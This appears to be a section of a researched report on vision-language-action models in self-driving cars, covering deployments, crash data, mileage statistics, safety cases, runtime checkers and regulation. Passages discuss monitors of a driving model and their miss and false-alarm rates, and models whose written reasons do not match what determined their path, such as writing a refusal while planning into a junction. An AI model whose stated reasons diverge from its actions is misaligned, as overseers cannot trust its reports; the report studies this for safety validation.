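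Nvidia sells its Alpamayo models as part of the Alpamayo Stack, which the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen for at least 25,000 robotaxis that Lucid will build for Europe. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the first cars will collect data in Madrid in 2027, initially without riders, and that this still needs regulatory approval. None of Nvidia's other European projects was running as a full commercial service in late October 2026, according to Potter in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. In the United States, Nvidia plans to launch robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026).

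The Mercedes-Benz CLA was supposed to be the first car sold with Alpamayo. In January 2026, Electrek reported that the Level 2 system would launch in the US that quarter. Mercedes-Benz's page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November, now gives a launch date of the first half of 2027 for both the United States and Germany. Chinese customers already have a system with the same name, but Mercedes-Benz developed it with a different partner, Momenta. Counting crashes by product name will eventually mix the two systems.

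### What Tesla and Waymo have disclosed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system in the cars Tesla sells. In October 2025 Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described it as a single network that turns camera video into control commands and can produce extra outputs, including language. A network can output language without having started as a vision-language model, so his description doesn't establish that FSD is a VLA.

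Tesla also operates the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The company began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo has disclosed more. EMMA was a research model, but in December 2025 the company described the foundation model behind its robotaxis. One part quickly combines the sensor data, while a slower "Driving VLM", trained with the help of Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Another network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. Waymo distils smaller models from this system to run in its cars. Hu and colleagues' broad definition, which includes dual systems, might cover this design, though Waymo itself calls it a foundation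 model.

| System | Status in December 2026 | SAE level | Does the maker describe a VLA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng, cars for sale | On the road in China | 2 | Yes |
| XPeng robotaxi | Demonstration rides in Guangzhou | 4, by local approval | Yes |
| Li Auto VLA Driver | On the road in China | 2 | Yes |
| Nvidia Alpamayo Stack | In development with carmakers and ride-hailing companies | 2 and 4 planned | Yes, as one part of the stack |
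| Wayve AI Driver | Mercedes-Benz has chosen it for a new model | 2 in that model | For an earlier research model |
| Tesla FSD | On the road | 2 | No, an end-to-end network |
| Waymo robotaxi | Commercial service | 4 | No, a foundation model with a vision-language part |

### Company figures

Companies publish usage figures more readily than safety figures. According to 爱范儿, XPeng reports that drivers used assistance for more than half of their mileage in the first month after the second-generation VLA came out. This suggests that owners like it, but drivers who supervise carefully could make even a fairly poor system usable. Monika lists vehicle use, dispatching, costs and fleet management as the data XPeng plans to collect during the Guangzhou demonstration, but does not list crashes or remote takeovers.

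Some company figures are hard to interpret. CleanTechnica reports that XPeng's model learned from nearly 100 million video clips, "equivalent to roughly 65,000 years of human driving experience". If a year of experience means an hour of driving a day, that comes to about 24 million hours, so the average clip would have to last 14 minutes, much longer than training clips usually are. XPeng may instead mean that an ordinary driver would need 65,000 years to meet as many unusual events.

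In August 2025, Li Auto's head of assisted driving, Lang Xianpeng, said owners had one accident per 600,000 kilometres when driving themselves and one per 3.5 to 4 million kilometres with assistance on. The company's VLA had only just reached its first customers, so the assisted-driving figure mostly reflects its earlier software.

In November 2025, Tesla similarly reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with supervised FSD, against about 700,000 for the average US driver. Both companies compare a person supervising a driving system with a person driving alone, often on different roads.

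### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. These reports are more consistent than company announcements, but they don't include miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential. The requirement covers only US crashes, so it leaves out the Chinese fleets of XPeng and Li Auto, which are the clearest cases of VLAs on the road.

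Investigations reveal problems that average rates can hide. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD after reports of cars running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. It was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and in which 23 people were injured, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA had opened an earlier investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

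Dividing 14 crashes by 2.88 million cars would not give a reliable crash rate, because many owners rarely use FSD or don't have it switched on, and NHTSA receives reports of only some failures. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, but that count can't give a reliable rate either, for the same reasons.

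An open investigation isn't a finding of fault. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation it had opened in 2022 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). In the Cybercab case, NHTSA is checking how Tesla certified a car without manual controls, and the notice doesn't mention any crash.

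A recall is stronger evidence, because the maker accepts that something needs fixing. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in 2023 because its FSD Beta software could, among other things, roll through stop signs. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 after some of them passed stopped school buses. Both companies could fix the fault with a software update, so the cars involved soon ran a different version.

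### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that FSD was on, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Told CHP Full Self-Driving Was Active in Fatal I-80 Crash* (2026). The driver stayed at the scene and handed over dashcam video.

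The fullest account is IT之家's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (5 November 2026). According to the Highway Patrol's first review of the video, the car was travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h) when the man walked from the right shoulder across the lanes. The car braked and steered left, but its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then struck him as he lay on the road, and it didn't stop.

Investigators had not established that FSD was on. They had not published a check of the vehicle's data, issued a citation or decided who was responsible.

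The video also can't show whether the software or the driver braked. Walford writes that "the system" began the braking and steering, but adds that police had not independently extracted the car's logs. Even an immediate response might have come too late, because a car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. To judge the software, investigators would need to know when the man became visible, when the car detected him and whether the software or the driver was in control.

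A crash in Texas shows why a driver's statement isn't enough to establish what caused a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to early reports, the car was using driver assistance. Federal investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026), which overrode FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

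In another October crash, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield and hit a patrol car, injuring two officers. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the driver said he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that reports disagree on whether FSD was on. If it was, the car was driving without the human supervision that a Level 2 system depends on.

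### A peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers

The best comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo employees. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with human crashes in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

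Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployment and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo supplied the mileage and its staff did the analysis, which is a reason for some caution. But the crashes come from mandatory reports, and the matching addresses the most obvious objection, that robotaxis might drive on easier roads. This evidence is far stronger than the figures for supervised driving from Tesla and Li Auto.

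The evidence still concerns one company's complete system, which includes LiDAR, radar and detailed maps. The mileage data end in January 2025, almost a year before Waymo described its Driving VLM, and the comparison can't show whether a vision-language model contributed.

### Why road records mislead

Supervision is the biggest problem with Level 2 figures. Let $e$ be the number of dangerous errors per mile and $q$ the share that the driver corrects in time. The crash rate from these errors is then

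$$c = e\,(1-q)$$

If a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99.5% of them, the car crashes once every 2 million miles. A system that makes ten times as many errors has the same crash rate if its driver corrects 99.95% of them. The second driver may well be more careful because the system needs more correcting. Without a driver, the first car would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 1,000.

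Drivers also choose where to use assistance, which can skew comparisons of crash rates. Suppose people have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in cities, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. Their average is 1.55. A system with the same crash rates on each type of road, but with 90% of its miles on motorways, averages 0.65. Its average is 58% lower only because it does more of its driving on motorways.

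Miles driven before a software change are limited evidence of how the system drives after it. Three months after its announcement about Level 4 ability, XPeng introduced a new version of the VLA with a memory of the previous 30 seconds and a world model that predicts other road users' behaviour for the next six seconds. 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026) lists these among several changes. The changes may well have improved the driving, but tests of the earlier version can't establish that they did.

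When a system's design is undisclosed, it is hard to tell what caused its good or bad record. NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack combines the VLA with independent safety safeguards. If the safeguards prevent a crash, the VLA's mistake won't appear in the crash data. Lao Siji's speed rule similarly hid some of its network's errors in simulation.

### How many miles it takes

Deaths are rare even with human drivers, so a fleet needs an enormous mileage before their absence means much. The calculation for rare failures in simulated drives also works for deaths per mile. With no deaths in $n$ miles, the 95% upper bound on a fleet's death rate is

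$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

a result known as the rule of three. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so

$$n = \frac{3}{1.20 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

The US rate has been falling since 2021. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement would rise to 273 million.

These figures assume that nobody dies. After one death, the upper bound is about $4.74/n$, and the fleet would need 395 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2024 human rate. To show that its rate is at most half the human rate, it would need 500 million miles without a death.

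A fleet only as safe as the average driver would also probably fail the test, because it would have a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. It would need to be 4.3 times as safe to have a 50% chance.

The national rate is a rough benchmark. It covers all roads, old cars and drunk drivers, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. A company that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars should compare its rate with the rate at which other vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

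XPeng's first 2,000 test rides came to about 12,400 miles if they averaged 10 kilometres, and the fleet would need 20,000 times as many miles to reach this scale. A software update can also restart the count of miles. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year and receive new software every two months, each version covers about 8.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a version's death rate is 30 times the 2024 human rate. A developer could carry over evidence from earlier versions, but would first have to show that the update introduced no new dangerous failures.

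At the same annual mileage, a hundred test cars would take 50 years to reach 250 million miles, while Bolt's planned 25,000 would take about ten weeks. If those 25,000 cars caused deaths at twice the human rate, about six people would probably die in that time. A company can therefore confirm from mileage alone that its fleet matches the human death rate only after exposing the public to the risk. Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, which is why Kusano and colleagues could find clear differences with 56.7 million miles.

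### What the record shows about VLAs

Waymo's results show that cars without a human driver can have fewer injury crashes than people do on comparable roads. They don't show the same for XPeng's robotaxi, which has different sensors and no detailed maps. Companies have put VLAs on the road, mostly under supervision, but the record so far doesn't show whether they are safer or more dangerous than human drivers or vision-action models.

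To find out whether the language model helps, a company would have to run versions with and without it in similar cars on the same roads. XPeng could provide useful evidence much sooner by publishing its robotaxi mileage, crashes and remote takeovers for each software version. Takeovers are an imperfect measure because cautious staff may intervene when the car would have handled the situation safely. But they should happen far more often than crashes, so a dangerous fault could be detected after thousands of miles instead of millions.

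## Safety arguments and regulation: what could justify driverless use

A developer can't collect enough mileage to prove a driverless car safe before putting it on the road, so it has to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in central Guangzhou without a driver". An argument divides the claim into smaller ones, and each of the smallest needs evidence, such as a test result. The case also lists the conditions under which the claim holds. This structure lets a reviewer object to a specific step, for example because the tests behind it covered only dry roads.

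### A safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for SimLingo and turns parts of it into templates for other models. It focuses on language input because earlier safety cases for learned driving systems did not cover passengers who can tell the car what to do. A passenger might ask the car to reverse when someone is behind it, or to overtake or speed up when it is unsafe.

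The method begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a standard procedure in the car industry. Analysts list the system's intended functions, how each could fail, and what each failure would cause in different driving situations. They then rate how severe, likely and controllable each result would be. For SimLingo, the analysis covers five functions and nine situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. These situations describe what the car is doing but leave out much of what could make an instruction dangerous, such as fog or a child beside the road.

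The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, provided it drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor. Even if complete, the safety case would therefore not support driving on a real street. The supporting claims mostly follow from the five functions, and existing test results leave large gaps in the evidence for them.

| Claim | Relevant result | Problem |
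|---|---|---|
| Processes camera information properly | Finishes about two thirds of Bench2Drive routes | Doesn't isolate what the model detects |
| Reaches the destination | The same result | Counts against the claim |
| Comments on the driving | Comments scored 51.8 in the RT-VLA tests | Doesn't show that comments match what determined the path |
| Accepts safe instructions | Fulfilled 15 *Language2Drive* requests in at least one wording | Failed 9 of the 15 in another wording |
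| Rejects dangerous instructions | Neither benchmark tests this | No measured refusal rate |

(The fifth function, "align the action space", is too vague to match to a result.)

The patterns help expose such gaps. The procedure is to divide each claim until a test could support it, then search the system's documentation for that test. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions, conflicting perception, and explainability to future work.

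### One branch in full: "Go now" at a red light

Suppose a passenger who is late for a train says "go now" while the car is waiting at a red light. In the published pattern, the branch runs from "SimLingo is sufficiently safe" to "it rejects dangerous instructions", and then to the intersection case. A developer could continue it like this:

1. The car receives the passenger's words correctly. Speech-recognition tests in a noisy cabin could support this claim.
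2. The model detects the red light and the crossing traffic. This needs tests with different lights, weather and obstructions.
3. The planned path keeps the car behind the stop line. This needs closed-loop drives with many wordings of the request.
4. The car does move off after the same words when the light is green and the junction is clear.

The third claim concerns the path because a model could write a refusal, such as "I must wait for the light", and still plan a path into the junction.

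The fourth claim is needed to interpret the third, because a model that ignores every instruction would reject all the dangerous ones. The *Language2Drive* results suggest that several models come close to ignoring instructions. There is also a practical reason to accept safe instructions, which Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues justify partly by the penalty points a car would otherwise collect. The developer should therefore test each request in two scenes, one where obeying is dangerous and one where it is safe, and count a success only if the car responds correctly in both.

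If a car refuses all 1,000 test requests to enter a junction when doing so is dangerous, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. If passengers make such a request once in 1,000 rides, the car would wrongly obey at most about once in 333,000 rides. This estimate assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the 1,000 tests use only 20 wordings, they provide much weaker evidence about how the car would respond to a new one.

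An ambiguous request is harder to fit into this branch. "Stop here" may mean the kerb ahead or the lane the car is in, so the request can't be labelled safe or dangerous until the model has interpreted "here". The developer would need another claim, perhaps that the car asks the passenger to clarify or continues to the next safe stopping place, and evidence that it does so in time.

HARA also shows how removing the driver can make safety requirements stricter. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures of vehicle electronics, combines the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Adding the ratings gives the same level as the standard's table, with a total of 10 meaning D and 9 meaning C. A collision at the junction could kill someone (severity 3), cars are at junctions on most drives (exposure 4), and without a driver the error would be hard to control (controllability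 3), so the level is D. If a supervising driver could usually brake in time, controllability might be 2 and the level C.

### Why standard methods fit badly

In a modular stack, engineers can turn a safety goal into requirements for separate parts. Perception might have to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres, and planning might have to leave a certain gap. Guan and colleagues note that each module has a clear technical objective and failures that are relatively easy to interpret. In a driving VLA, no part is dedicated to detecting pedestrians, and the backbone's features have no agreed meaning that a requirement could refer to. Engineers can still certify the parts around the network. NVIDIA's in-car operating system, DriveOS, has an ISO 26262 certificate at level D, but the certificate covers the software that runs the model, not the model's choice of path.

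A model's outputs can also vary between runs of the same scene. Alpamayo-R1's action expert starts from random noise, and models that sample tokens may choose different ones each time. If a model fails in 5% of runs of a scene, it has a 95% chance of passing a single test. Developers can fix the random seed to make a run repeatable, but passing with one seed doesn't show that the model would drive safely with others.

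Finally, HARA needs a list of failures, and nobody can write a complete one for a network with billions of parameters. For example, it would have been hard to predict that repeating the word "depicts" in ORION's text would slow the car. A search for faulty components would have missed this problem because no component had broken.

Newer standards address some of these problems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO/TS 5083, described in BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and 4 systems, including after deployment. Developers can use these documents to organize evidence, but they still have to produce the missing test results.

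### A checker or a second driving system

One response is to let the VLA propose paths and have a simpler system check them or take over. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described such a design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car runs an Alpamayo-based model alongside a conventional driving stack. A separate evaluator assesses whether the model can handle the situation safely, and if not, the conventional stack drives.

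A conventional fallback stack makes the safety argument easier because engineers can write requirements for it and trace its decisions. They need to prove only that the evaluator recognizes unsafe situations and that the stack can handle them, not that the VLA is always safe. But the evaluator may miss an unsafe plan that looks normal because the model failed to detect a pedestrian. The conventional stack may also do badly in the unusual scenes for which the developer added the VLA, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

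Shared causes of failure are a more general problem. Let $e$ be the rate of dangerous plans, $s$ the share whose cause also defeats the checker, and $m$ the chance that the checker misses any other dangerous plan. If the fallback always drives safely once it takes over, the remaining rate is

$$r = e\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,]$$

Suppose the model makes a dangerous plan every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, one dangerous plan gets through every million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous plans have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, such as glare in a shared camera, one gets through about every 92,000 miles. A checker with its own LiDAR or radar would therefore be more useful than a second program that reads the same images.

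Lao Siji's speed rule, which prevented most of its at-fault front collisions in simulation, is a much simpler checker with the same weakness. It relies on the network's own estimate of the vehicle ahead, so it can't help when the network misses that vehicle. It also doesn't cover crossing traffic.

False alarms also limit what a checker can do. The best text-and-path monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* wrongly flagged 4 of 74 consistent plans. At ten plans a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds if the alarms were independent. A car can't stop or hand over control that often, and braking suddenly on a motorway is itself hazardous.

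### Statistical evidence from the whole system

The other response is to treat the car as a single unit and measure how often it fails. This avoids the need for requirements inside the network, allows for varying outputs, and counts failures that nobody predicted. It also covers the checker, the remote staff and anything else that affects the result.

Evidence from road driving comes late because it takes so many miles to collect, and a software update can mean that earlier miles no longer count. Developers can expand deployment in stages so that early faults affect fewer people. They can also add simulated drives to the evidence, provided they show that failures in the simulator correspond to failures on the road.

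Overall crash rates are weak evidence for the parts of a safety case that cover rare situations. If passengers seldom ask a car to run a red light, a fleet could have an excellent crash record even though none of its cars had ever received that request at a busy junction. A convincing case for driverless use would therefore need targeted tests for known hazards, an independent fallback for some of the unknown ones, and fleet data to identify hazards that the tests and fallback missed.

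### The UN rules

Recent UN rules follow much the same approach. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts on automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for countries to incorporate into their own law, while Regulation No. 185 would let countries recognize one another's approvals.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that the rules would probably take effect within about a month.

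The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must pass an audit of their safety management, submit a safety case, show that their test methods are credible, and report on performance after deployment. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This approach suits end-to-end models, which may pass a fixed test and fail a slightly different one, but the result depends heavily on how well the authority can judge a safety case.

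### The EU, the United States and China

The EU already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, but its small-series scheme lets a manufacturer register only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) lifted this limit for automated valet parking, which has a top speed of 30 km/h. If Bolt's 25,000 planned robotaxis were all of one type and the limit stayed in place, registering them would take almost 17 years.

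In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior approval from NHTSA. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation. The United States can adopt all or part of it, or notify the UN that it can't. For now, the main federal checks on a deployed model are crash reports, investigations and recalls.

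China has separate mandatory standards for assisted and automated driving. The standard for assisted driving (Level 2), GB 47955-2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and will cover cars like those XPeng and Li Auto sell. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training.

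China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 is GB 44721-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. As in the UN rules, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company, an audit of its safety documents, and independent tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. XPeng's current approval in Guangzhou predates these requirements, so it doesn't show that the robotaxi meets them.

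### Explanations, recordings and model updates

None of these rules appears to require a car to write reasons for its driving. A UN working group is discussing the issue, and Japan has summarized the views of governments and industry on end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, both consider explainability important, as well as finding the root cause of failures. But they think Regulation 185 generally suits end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be treated as a special case. Japan proposes further work, which could lead to amendments or new guidance. In November 2026, China published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including two on developing and testing end-to-end systems. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, notes that the documents would not be mandatory.

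Data recording is a much firmer requirement. The UN rules call for a recorder, and a May 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require it to store camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. China has a separate mandatory recording standard, GB 44497-2024. Its Supreme People's Court told courts in September 2026 that they may order companies to hand over complete driving data after a crash. Investigators could use such recordings to rerun a VLA on what its cameras captured, if the company has also kept the exact version of the model.

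Rules on updates generally depend on what the update changes. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether new software affects an approved system and, if it does, to go back to the approval authority. Since 2021, China's industry ministry has barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions online without approval. In the United States there is no federal approval to renew. Retraining makes the UN test hard to apply, because changing a network's weights to improve its lane changes can also alter how it responds to pedestrians.

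### Readable reasons as safety evidence

NVIDIA (2026) argues that Alpamayo's written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". It says they support the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 and can be used to tell whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or path generation.

The objection is that this diagnosis works only if the text reflects what determined the path, and the intervention tests found that it often doesn't. Agreement between the two provides surprisingly little evidence. In the DRIFT experiments, the match rate was 93.2% when the planner used the language model's output and 87.2% when it didn't. Suppose a reviewer initially considers these two designs equally likely. After one match, the probability that the planner uses the text is

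$$\frac{0.932}{0.932 + 0.872} \approx 52\%$$

A mismatch would lower it to about 35%. Thousands of matches would give the reviewer more evidence, but only if the reviewer knew the expected rates for both designs, and these rates differ between models.

The published Alpamayo models are teachers for the smaller models meant for cars. A teacher's explanation of a scene is not evidence of why the smaller model chose its path, even if both chose the same one. To use explanations in a safety case, the developer would have to test those written by the model in the car, if it writes any.

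Engineers can reasonably use a model's written reasons as leads, and as inputs to a monitor whose error rates the developer has measured. Before those reasons are used to support a claim about why the car acts as it does, intervention tests on the deployed version should confirm that they are linked to its actions. Removing a pedestrian from recorded scenes directly tests whether the pedestrian affects what the car does. This test works equally well on a model that produces no text, so a regulator could require evidence about causes without requiring written reasons.
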